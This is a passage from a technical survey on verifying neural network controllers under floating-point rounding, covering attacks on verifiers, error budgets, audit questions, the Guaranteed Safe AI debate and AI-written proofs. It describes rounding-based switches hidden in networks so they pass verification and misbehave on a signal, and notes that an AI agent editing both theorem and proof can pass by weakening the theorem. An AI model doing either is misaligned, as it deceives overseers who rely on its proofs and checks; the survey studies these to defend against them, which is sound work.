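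Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a small network that makes the verifier MIPVerify prove a false claim. The trick depends on the sum ω + 1 - ω, which is always 1 for real numbers. In double precision with ω = 2⁵⁴, ω + 1 rounds to ω, so the sum comes out as 0. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the right answer. MIPVerify passes the network's equations to a general-purpose solver, and the user has little control over the order in which the solver adds the terms.

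The team tested 500 settings of the network, each with 17 values of ω. Every version assigns some inputs between 0 and 1 to one class and the rest to another. But MIPVerify reported every time, with each of three solvers, that no input changes the class.

A weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to notice, so Zombori and colleagues also spread it over 20 or 50 layers. With 20 layers, the typical weight is only about 6.5. MIPVerify still gave the wrong answer in more than 90% of tests with ω = 2⁵⁴ and in every test with a larger ω. An attacker could hide such a component in a larger network as a switch, and the network would pass verification and then misbehave on a chosen signal. A very small change to the weights disables this attack, but the team expects that others exist.

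### When the deployed network rounds

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked ordinary trained image classifiers without changing their weights. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just verify that no small change would alter the network's answer. They then found an altered image that almost changed the answer and adjusted its pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 until the running network gave a different answer.

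The experiment covered 64 images and five standard ways of running the same network on ordinary processors and graphics chips. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds more, accounted for 32 of the successes. Because MIPVerify also rounds, the experiment does not separate failures caused by rounding in the verifier from those caused by rounding in the network.

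A network can behave differently depending on the machine that runs it. Suppose one unit in the robot's network adds 2²⁴, 1 and -2²⁴ in that order to get a sum s, and the network adds 25(1 - s) cm/s to an otherwise safe speed. In both real arithmetic and double precision, s = 1, so the extra term is 0 and the robot never hits the wall. In single precision, the 32-bit format that most networks use, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so s = 0 and the network outputs 25 cm/s even at the wall. If the processor combines the two large numbers first, s is 1 in single precision too.

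Tests on a double-precision workstation would not reveal the problem. A verifier that makes no rounding errors would also miss it, because the controller is safe over the real numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that ONNX, a common exchange format, does not necessarily fix the order of operations, so the network file may not be enough to determine whether the problem will occur.

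Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, isolates this second kind of failure by attacking the certifier of Tobler and colleagues, which computes with exact fractions. The false certificates found for three normally trained networks covered only distances of about 0.000002 or less. A search at the distances normally used for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3, found none.

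Murray then added a constant of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit-recognition network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. Over the real numbers, this changes almost nothing. But single-precision numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes most of the fine detail. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of the approved images, the search found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

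Whether a network is harmless or dangerous depends on the size of the rounding error, not on how carefully the proof was done. A user therefore has to bound that error, even when nobody is likely to tamper with the weights.

### Rounding outward and checking exactly

The simplest remedy is for the verifier to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For 0.1 + 0.2, this gives an interval that includes 0.3, so the comparison with 0.3 is "unknown" instead of false. The interval monitors described earlier use the same idea while the machine runs. Outward rounding adds little computation, but it cannot confirm a bound that holds with no margin.

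Arithmetic on exact fractions has no rounding error, so it correctly confirms that 1/10 + 2/10 ≤ 3/10. An exact checker, like the one for Marabou's certificates, also protects against rounding errors in the search, because it rejects any certificate those errors have made invalid. However, exact arithmetic is slower than floating-point arithmetic.

Neither remedy alone covers the deployed network. Some verifiers widen their intervals to include the network's own rounding, but Jia and Rinard warn that the result then holds only for a particular way of running the network. Switching to the Winograd method or a 16-bit format would invalidate it. They also suggest removing rounding error from the network. If all weights and signals are multiples of fixed step sizes, the program can recover each exact value by rounding to the nearest permitted multiple. Integer-based controllers avoid the problem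 in the same way.

### An error budget

A third remedy is to leave the network unchanged and subtract a bound on the rounding error from the proven margin. Suppose a verifier proves that the real-number output stays at least 0.02 below its limit, and a separate analysis proves that rounding changes the output by at most 0.005. The computed output then stays at least 0.015 below the limit.

The remaining 0.015 can cover other errors:

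| Item | Amount | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for real numbers | | 0.020 |
| Rounding in the network | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Error in the actuator | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Sensor error of 0.002, stretched up to 3 times by the network | 0.006 | 0.003 |

Each error should appear in the table only once, so the last row does not belong there if the verifier already checked a box of inputs wide enough to include the sensor's error.

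An analysis bounds the rounding error layer by layer. Each layer scales the error it receives and adds some of its own. If each layer at most doubles the error and adds at most 0.001, the error is at most 0.001 after one layer, 0.003 after two and 0.007 after three, which is more than the 0.005 in the budget.

This analysis also exposes the network that behaves differently in single precision. The bound on the rounding error of a sum is roughly proportional to the total of the numbers' absolute values, whatever their order. For 2²⁴, 1 and -2²⁴, the bound is about 4, although the true sum is 1. Multiplying by 25 gives a possible error of about 100 cm/s, which is too large for any margin on the robot's speed to cover.

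### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray uses such a bound to repair the Lipschitz certifier. The original test requires the highest score to lead the others by more than εL. A larger Lipschitz bound L would not help, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical. The repaired test keeps the real-number L and requires

lead > εL + E₁ + E₂.

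E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at the given input, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. With L = 4, ε = 0.3 and both errors at most 0.01, the lead must exceed 1.22 instead of 1.2. The method also checks that no number in the calculation becomes too large for the format, because the error bounds would not hold if one did.

The worst-case bounds can be much larger than the real errors. Before deployment, a user can run the network in double precision as well and measure how far the two results differ at the given input. That difference, plus the very small bound for double precision, can replace part of the worst case. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified for four single-precision networks:

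| Test data | Ignoring the network's rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Clothing images | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Particle physics | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| Colour photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The loss is largest for the photographs because their inputs are large compared with the distance to certify, so rounding errors are large compared with εL. A network of the same design that recognises handwritten characters lost only about one percentage point. The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

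The repaired certifier rejected every false certificate from the attacks. It also sets up much faster: for the photograph network, the original took tens of hours to compute the Lipschitz bounds in exact fractions, while the new version takes 19.5 seconds in double precision and tracks the rounding. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. The certifier handles only networks whose activation functions introduce no rounding, which excludes sigmoid and tanh units. Like the original, it certifies only one output at a time.

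### Errors as an opponent in a game

A tiny error repeated in a closed loop can cause a crash. For example, a stopped robot can drift slowly into a wall. Braking earlier only delays the crash, so the robot must be able to reverse.

In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) check for this problem by treating errors as an opponent's moves in a game. One player, Demon, picks actions from a control envelope already proved safe for exact arithmetic. The other, Angel, picks the sensor, rounding and actuator errors within stated limits, and also controls the environment. The envelope is robust if Demon can keep the system safe however Angel plays.

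To prove robustness, it is enough to show that for every state in the invariant and every sensor error, the envelope permits some action that is still permitted in the true state after any output error. This condition is a formula about real numbers, and for polynomial models an algorithm can decide whether it holds. A negative answer may be a false alarm, because the condition can fail at a state the system never reaches.

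A robust envelope shows only that permitted actions exist. The second condition is therefore that the network's output remains permitted under every combination of errors. This extends VerSAILLE, a method that derives a condition on the network from a proved envelope. The verifier treats the errors as extra inputs, and the resulting guarantee has no time limit.

The robot example uses a formula in place of a network. At distance p from the wall, the controller sets the speed to 9.5 - 100/(p + 10) for one time unit, and both the sensor and the speed may be off by 0.25. If the robot is at the wall and the sensor reads 0.25, the controller commands a speed of about -0.256, which means reversing. Even if the actual speed is 0.25 higher, it is still about -0.006, so the robot does not move into the wall.

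This proof tolerates enough error for the controller to use less precise, faster arithmetic. Fixed-point formats store numbers as integers with a binary point in an agreed place, and each extra bit after the point halves the rounding error. The tool Daisy sets the number of bits for each variable to keep the total error within a given limit. With 32 bits throughout, the robot's controller had a rounding error of at most 0.00000537 and needed 68 clock cycles per decision. With a permitted error of 0.25, 17 bits were enough and a decision took 30 cycles. That design allows the entire 0.25 for rounding. If the motor can be off by 0.1, only 0.15 is left for rounding.

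The team then applied the method to trained networks for cruise control and for the two collision-avoidance networks that VerSAILLE had already proved safe over the real numbers:

| Network | Proof without errors | Proof with errors | Choosing the formats | Cycles per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 567 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 579 |
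| Collision avoidance, "do not climb" | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 655 |
| Collision avoidance, "do not descend" | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 656 |

The first cruise-control envelope was not robust. It permitted states in which only full braking could prevent a crash, so any loss of braking force would cause one. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope, proved it safe again, and then verified the network with an output error of up to 1.0.

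The other three networks choose from a short list of actions by comparing their scores. Any rounding error, however small, can change the choice for inputs where the scores are nearly tied. As with the two-threshold test, both actions must therefore be safe wherever rounding could switch between them. The three-action cruise controller met this condition with errors of up to 0.01.

The collision-avoidance networks needed 42 bits when all variables used the same format. Choosing a separate format for each variable saved 2 to 6% of the bits and hardly changed the time per decision, so it helped much less than in the robot example.

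The guarantee depends on tools that supply no certificates here, including Daisy, the hardware compiler and the network verifier nnenum. Zombori and colleagues noted in 2021 that nnenum used unreliable arithmetic for speed. A proof that accounts for rounding in the controller may therefore still be subject to rounding errors in the verifier.

### Tests that stay correct under rounding

Hand-written control code has the same difficulty with branches. In a line such as "if e ≥ 0, drive; otherwise, brake", a tiny rounding error can give the computed value of e the wrong sign and make the program take the wrong branch. The effect is large if the two branches do very different things.

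Laura Titolo, César Muñoz and colleagues, working with NASA, automated a repair in *Automatic Generation of Guard-Stable Floating-Point Code* (2020). Their tools start from a specification in real arithmetic and bound the rounding error of each tested expression. If the error in e is at most E, the generated C program has three cases:

1. If the computed e is at least E, take the first branch, because the true e is at least 0.
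2. If the computed e is less than -E, take the second branch, because the true e is negative.
3. Otherwise, issue a warning.

Whenever the program gives no warning, it takes the same branch as the specification. For the test 0.3 - (0.1 + 0.2) ≥ 0, the computed left side is about -0.00000000000000006. With an error bound of 0.0000000000000001, neither of the first two cases applies, so the program warns instead of wrongly reporting the inequality as false.

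The two-threshold test needs no warning because its designer has already shown that both actions are safe between the thresholds. The generated code does not assume this, so it needs the warning. In a controller, the natural response to the warning is a fallback such as braking, provided that someone has proved the fallback safe from every state where the warning can occur.

### Verifying the program itself

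The strongest remedy is to prove the property for the code that runs, with its exact number formats and order of operations. This approach needs no separate error bound, and it can reveal behaviour that is absent from the real-number model. For example, in real arithmetic the activation function x/(1 + |x|) never decreases as x grows, but in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof that relies on the function never decreasing would not hold for the running code.

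General-purpose verifiers for C programs can reason about rounding at this level of detail. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them, in their 2024 competition versions, on 912 small programs taken from neural network code. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time per program:

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
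| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |
| **Total** | **793** | **225** | **6,278** |

Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms about safe programs. The other 10, all from PeSCo, are more serious because they reported unsafe programs as safe. Many of the false alarms involved functions such as the exponential, whose exact rounding the C language leaves to each system. When the team supplied source code for these functions, almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong verdicts on the affected programs disappeared.

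The tools did best on single layers and functions. The benchmark's 296 questions about controllers trained by reinforcement learning involve networks with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 units. CBMC answered 80 of these correctly, and the other seven tools answered none. The expected answers to these questions are also less certain, because the "safe" labels come from verifiers that assume real arithmetic.

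Newer versions have not improved steadily. The 2025 version of ESBMC gave 231 correct verdicts and 10 wrong ones, while the 2026 version gave 114 correct and none wrong. Relying on a proof about C code also requires trusting the compiler, which can change the results again if it reorders additions for speed.

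## Comparing the methods and auditing a safety claim

A supplier who calls an AI controller "formally verified" may have used an extracted program, a runtime monitor, a network verifier, a reachability tool or a certificate checker. The table compares these methods, and its last row gives measured examples, not averages. Any guarantee about the machine also depends on the model of the plant and on the exact theorem proved.

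| | Extraction | Runtime monitoring | Network verification | Reachability analysis | Certificate checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | a program that computes an answer, such as a safe action | "allow" or a fallback, for each action | "holds", a violating input or "unknown" | sets that enclose every trajectory, then "safe" or "unknown" | "accept" or "reject" |
| Scope | finite data, or real numbers to any requested accuracy | a few comparisons per reading, backed by a real-valued theorem | every real input in a box | every real state and time in a range | whatever the certificate covers |
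| Horizon | set by the theorem | unlimited while the tests pass | one decision | usually a fixed time | a fixed time, or unlimited for an invariant |
| When it runs | whenever someone needs the answer | every control cycle | before use and after retraining | before use | after each search |
| Trusted | the extractor, the compiler and hand edits | sensors, timing, fallback and arithmetic solver | the verifier and the match with the deployed network | the tool and its rounding | the checker and whatever runs it |
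| Typical cost | 3 s for two digits of a simple trajectory | up to several person-months for the proof, then milliseconds per cycle | under 2 minutes per question for 300 units, hours to list every violation | 0.5 s to 58 minutes per problem | 25 s per network proof, 16 s to 31 minutes per plant run |

Extraction and monitoring mainly take people's time, because somebody has to prove a theorem about the plant, while network verification and reachability analysis mainly take computing time. Certificate checking removes the need to trust another method's search for a proof, but it adds to the total work because it cannot find the proof itself.

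### Constructive proof and certificate

A constructive proof supplies a method for finding answers, while a certificate lets people use an unverified method. Let φ(x) mean that x is a permitted input, and ψ(x, y) that y is a correct answer for x. Software extracts a program f from a constructive proof that every permitted x has a correct y. The proof guarantees, before anyone runs f, that ψ(x, f(x)) holds for every x satisfying φ(x).

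With certificates, an untrusted program returns an answer y and extra data w, and a checker C reads x, y and w. Only one theorem is needed:

if C(x, y, w) accepts, then ψ(x, y).

The theorem doesn't depend on which program produced the answer, so that program may be a neural network, contain bugs or differ from the one its supplier named. However, it may never produce a certificate that passes. An extracted program always returns an answer eventually, though it may take far too long.

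A certificate covers one input, but that input can include a whole network. If x is the robot's network and a speed limit, y is "the limit holds", and w is a list of multipliers, then one accepted certificate covers every distance in the box. Retraining the network changes x, so the engineers need a new certificate.

A finished proof in Lean or Rocq is itself a certificate that the proof assistant's small core checks. A constructive proof that "the limit holds or some input breaks it" can also yield a program that returns evidence with its verdict, as long as extraction doesn't erase the evidence.

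Certificates also differ in what they prove about bad inputs. A weak certificate proves that either the input was not permitted or the answer is correct, while a strong one also proves which. Suppose a faulty sensor reports a distance of -40 cm and a planner returns a speed of 10 cm/s. A weak certificate could pass because the input was not permitted, and the robot would act on a meaningless speed. A controller therefore needs a strong certificate or a separate check of its inputs.

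### A rule for choosing

1. If a computer can list every state, compute the exact safe set and check the controller in each state.
2. Otherwise, look for an invariant of the plant in which every state has a safe action.
3. If such an invariant exists and the controller is unknown or likely to change, turn the invariant into a runtime monitor.
4. If the invariant exists and the controller is fixed, use a network verifier to prove that the controller always picks a safe action.
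5. If nobody can find an invariant, use reachability analysis and state the time limit.

Extraction is useful when the project needs a new program, such as a fallback controller or a trajectory solver. At every step, a tool that produces certificates is preferable to one that doesn't.

**A finite decision table.** The grid robot has only 44 states, so the first step applies. Size limits this method, since a table for six variables with 100 values each takes 125 GB at one bit per state.

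**The robot with an unknown neural controller.** A network verifier can't be used because the controller's weights are unavailable. The robot can stop safely at any distance, so a monitor can replace any speed that fails its test with a stop command. If the robot might roll after stopping on a slope, the designer would have to find another safe fallback before using a monitor.

**A fixed network on a nonlinear plant.** Suppose a trained network flies a drone. The engineers first search for a barrier function or a control envelope, then use a verifier to check the network against it. If the search fails, a reachability tool may still prove that the drone will fly safely for 5 seconds. The operator then needs a plan for what happens after that, such as a backup controller that can take over from every state the drone could be in by then. In both cases, a runtime test of the plant model is worth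 keeping because the real drone may not follow the equations.

### Six questions for an audit

The order matters, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. *Which statement did the supplier prove?* Ask for the theorem and its definitions, not a summary. Look at what "every" and "some" apply to: a list of zero doses satisfied the first formula in the vancomycin study. Check that the model always leaves the controller an action, and that at least one real controller meets the conditions.

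2. *Over which states and times?* Ask for the starting states, the range of each input and the horizon, and whether the theorem covers the motion between control steps. Two collision-avoidance networks passed for level flight, but a partial search found violations when the other aircraft climbed or descended.

3. *For which arithmetic?* A proof over the real numbers does not cover a network that rounds, as Murray's attacks on a correct certifier showed. Ask for the number format, the order of operations and a fingerprint of the network file.

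4. *With what margin?* The answer should be a number with a unit, next to a list of the errors it has to absorb. If two teams have each used the same 3 cm, one for the sensor and the other for the brakes, the margin is too small.

5. *Which unverified tools does the result rely on?* Ask for certificates and for the list of axioms behind the theorem. Two reachability tools returned bounds that the exact solution exceeds.

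6. *Under which assumptions about the plant and sensors?* Ask who measured each constant, and what the machine does when an assumption fails. On one simulated course, the plant test failed about two-thirds of the time.

### A true result behind a false claim

Suppose a supplier advertises a neural cruise controller as "formally verified never to hit the car ahead". The evidence is a reachability run in which both cars start at 25 m/s, 30 to 50 m apart, and the car ahead brakes at 2 m/s². The computed gap stays at or above 6 m for 5 s.

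The statement concerns the right quantity, so the claim survives the first question. It fails the second. In one run that fits the evidence, the cars start 30 m apart. The controlled car holds its speed for 4 s, then brakes at 2 m/s² for 1 s. At the 5 s mark it is travelling at 23 m/s, the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s and the gap is 6 m. Even if the controlled car now brakes at its limit of 6 m/s², the gap t seconds later is

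6 - 8t + 2t²,

which is 0 at t = 1. The cars collide 6 s after the start, although the tool's result is correct.

The other questions would reveal further problems if, for example, the supplier had compressed the network to 8 bits after the analysis or had no certificate for the run. The sixth question reveals the most serious problem, because a driver in an emergency brakes much harder than 2 m/s² and the proof does not cover that case.

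An accurate version of the claim would be: "In our model, from these starting states, the gap stays at or above 6 m for 5 s if the car ahead brakes at 2 m/s²." To support the original claim, the supplier would need an invariant that compares the two cars' stopping distances, like the one in the highway proof.

### Can a model of the world support a guarantee?

A wider dispute about AI safety also centres on assumptions about the plant. "Guaranteed safe AI" is a family of proposals by David Dalrymple and colleagues. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes their common design. A verifier uses a mathematical model of the world to check a powerful AI system's outputs against a safety specification before those outputs can affect the world.

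Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that such models are too weak to support strong guarantees, because a proof applies to symbols and not to the world. For example, engineers on the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used a formal tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites a historical failure rate of about 50% for Mars missions, with software responsible for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only to about 40%.

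The problem grows as the claim becomes more ambitious. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. Dickson adds that nobody can easily confirm that a physical machine matches the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden faults.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough.

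The best reply is that a model can be sound without being exact. Ammann gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be correct without specifying the exact temperature. The same approach reduces the need for complete data about starting conditions, since the model can allow for every value in a range.

Dalrymple also maintains that a program can compute, in finite time, sound bounds for a model with uncountably many states. The enclosure for x' = x² is a small example. If the bounds are too loose to approve a controller, the controller stays switched off, which reduces usefulness but not safety.

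Steve Omohundro, who proposed "provably safe systems" with Max Tegmark, stresses that designers are free to choose what they build. The halting problem rules out a program that verifies all software, but engineers don't need one, because they can build only what they can verify and refuse to deploy the rest. The controllers in this field support his point, since networks trained for verification, or built from small integers, are much easier to prove safe than ordinary ones.

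A narrower specification can also avoid the hardest modelling. A DNA synthesiser that must reject sequences on a list only needs to compare finite strings. That property is finitary, and checking it doesn't require simulating a human body. However, it is weaker than "harmless", because a new pathogen would not be on the list.

These replies don't remove the need for evidence from outside the proof, because whether a model encloses the real machine's behaviour is an empirical question. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot whose designers modelled the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The model was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it has no certified error bound. Ammann's answer is a runtime monitor that hands control to a backup when the data stop fitting the model. In one such design, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover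 over the next two time steps. This works if the monitor detects the mismatch while recovery is still possible.

Restricting the design also has a weakness. Rules for building bridges work because the engineers who follow them want the bridge to stand. An AI system that searched for a bad design within the rules might find one, and a proof that the design follows the rules would not reveal the flaw. Training a network hard against an imperfect simulator creates a milder version of this risk.

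Dickson and Ammann disagree less about small machines than they appear to. Dickson accepts that vehicles will benefit from onboard proofs about approximate models, and Ammann accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model. Both positions allow the conditional theorems that current methods prove. The remaining question is how often the conditions hold, which people can measure for a given robot. Dickson has the stronger case on claims about misinformation or harm to people in general, because nobody has a model of these with a known error.

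### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Dalrymple's proposal became a programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to show that AI could run physical systems, such as energy grids, under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

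ARIA has since changed that plan. In the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that it stopped a funding round for a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled the second funding round for cyber-physical applications, but projects from the first round continue to their planned end. Ammann is now the director, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser.

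In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The first applications are now in cybersecurity. Controllers remain a later goal, with a certificate covering the combination of a main controller, a monitor and a backup. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, rolling funding is open for cybersecurity, and theory projects on certifying AI agents and on certificates for random systems are still active.

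ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and to politics, not to a failure of physical modelling, so the change doesn't settle the dispute. It does delay the evidence, because software handles finite data and a verified firewall would provide little information about whether anyone can bound the behaviour of a power grid.

### Proofs written by AI

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs more than with models and specifications. The results of 2026 fit the first half of that prediction.

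The largest proofs by AI agents come from ordinary software. Kan (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, reports that an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, a logic for programs that run in parallel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* describes a 2026 project in which a team of agents verified a small operating system. The project has 1.6 million lines of Rocq, most of which nobody has to read because Rocq checks them.

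Finishing a whole project is harder than proving single statements. In the benchmark *Vero* (2026), GPT-5.5 satisfied 87.3% of the specifications when it wrote both code and proofs, but it still had difficulty with complete repositories. If a project had 20 specifications and the model satisfied each one independently at that rate, it would satisfy all 20 about 7% of the time.

AI systems can also prove theorems about continuous motion. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) connected GPT-5 to the prover KeYmaera X. The model proposes a proof script, the prover runs it, and the model summarises what went wrong before trying again. The team tested this on five problems, including a train with air brakes and a reactor's cooling system, which had taken a human expert about three days to prove. KeYmaera X's own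 automation solved none of the five. GPT-5 solved two when it received the full record of failed attempts, and all five when it received the summaries. Each problem had a budget of $24 and eight runs.

One of the five shows what the model had to find. A forest department must keep prey x and predators y above minimum numbers. It can add animals only at unpredictable moments, and the populations follow

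x' = ax - bxy, y' = dxy - gy.

Both rates are 0 when x = g/d and y = a/b. For example, with a = 2, b = 1, d = 1 and g = 3, that point is x = 3 and y = 2. If the department tops up both populations to this point, they stay there however long the next gap lasts. The proof holds for any length of time, whereas a similar problem in the 2025 reachability competition covered 3.64 time units.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose Lyapunov and barrier functions for 105 problems. Solvers or Lean then checked every condition, including near the equilibrium, a region many tools leave unchecked. The system verified 81 problems, compared with 63 when the model had one attempt and no feedback. Solvers alone could not finish the proof for 22 of the 81.

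In one example, the function 1 - x₁² - x₂² had to increase over time at every point on the circle of radius 1, where it equals zero. Three of the four solvers were ruled out because the equations contain a cosine and the plane is unbounded, and the fourth ran out of time. On its third attempt in Lean, the agent proved that the rate of change is at least 3/10. Solvers checked the other three conditions, so the safety claim still depends on the solvers being correct. In the worked examples of both Cao and colleagues and Kabra and colleagues, the controllers are formulas, which are easier to reason about than neural networks.

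This evidence suggests that AI sharply reduces the work of finding proofs, invariants and certificates. That matters most for runtime monitors, where the main work is the safety proof. It should also make proofs easier to redo after the model changes. Using AI this way requires little trust in it, because a proof assistant rejects a wrong proof whoever wrote it.

Rounding can also prevent a proof. AdaCore's *MARS Rover GNC* (2026) describes an agent that worked on the program that estimates a simulated rover's position. In about four hours, the agent proved that no calculation in the estimator could overflow, provided that the inputs stay within stated limits. The engineer then wanted a proof that the estimate stays within those limits through the 13 prediction steps between satellite fixes. Such properties often hold for real numbers, but the agent could not prove this one because rounding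 made the provable bounds grow too quickly, and a testing tool found a counterexample to one crucial lemma. The limits came from the simulator, and AdaCore warns that such constants need careful validation against the physical world.

Checking proofs also takes time, and the operating-system team monitors how long Rocq takes because slow proofs delay every later change. AI doesn't make a sensor more accurate or improve a vehicle's brakes either.

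The effort of writing and reviewing the theorem statement grows in importance. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which covers security software written by AI agents, found that the bottleneck moved from writing code to specifying it correctly. An agent allowed to edit both the theorem and the proof can succeed by weakening the theorem. Cao and colleagues prevent this by locking the statement first and rejecting any proof that adds axioms or leaves gaps.

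A fixed statement can still be the wrong one, so *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends testing specifications as well as reviewing them. For the robot, a simple test is to replace the controller with one that always drives at 25 cm/s. If the safety proof still succeeds, the statement is wrong.
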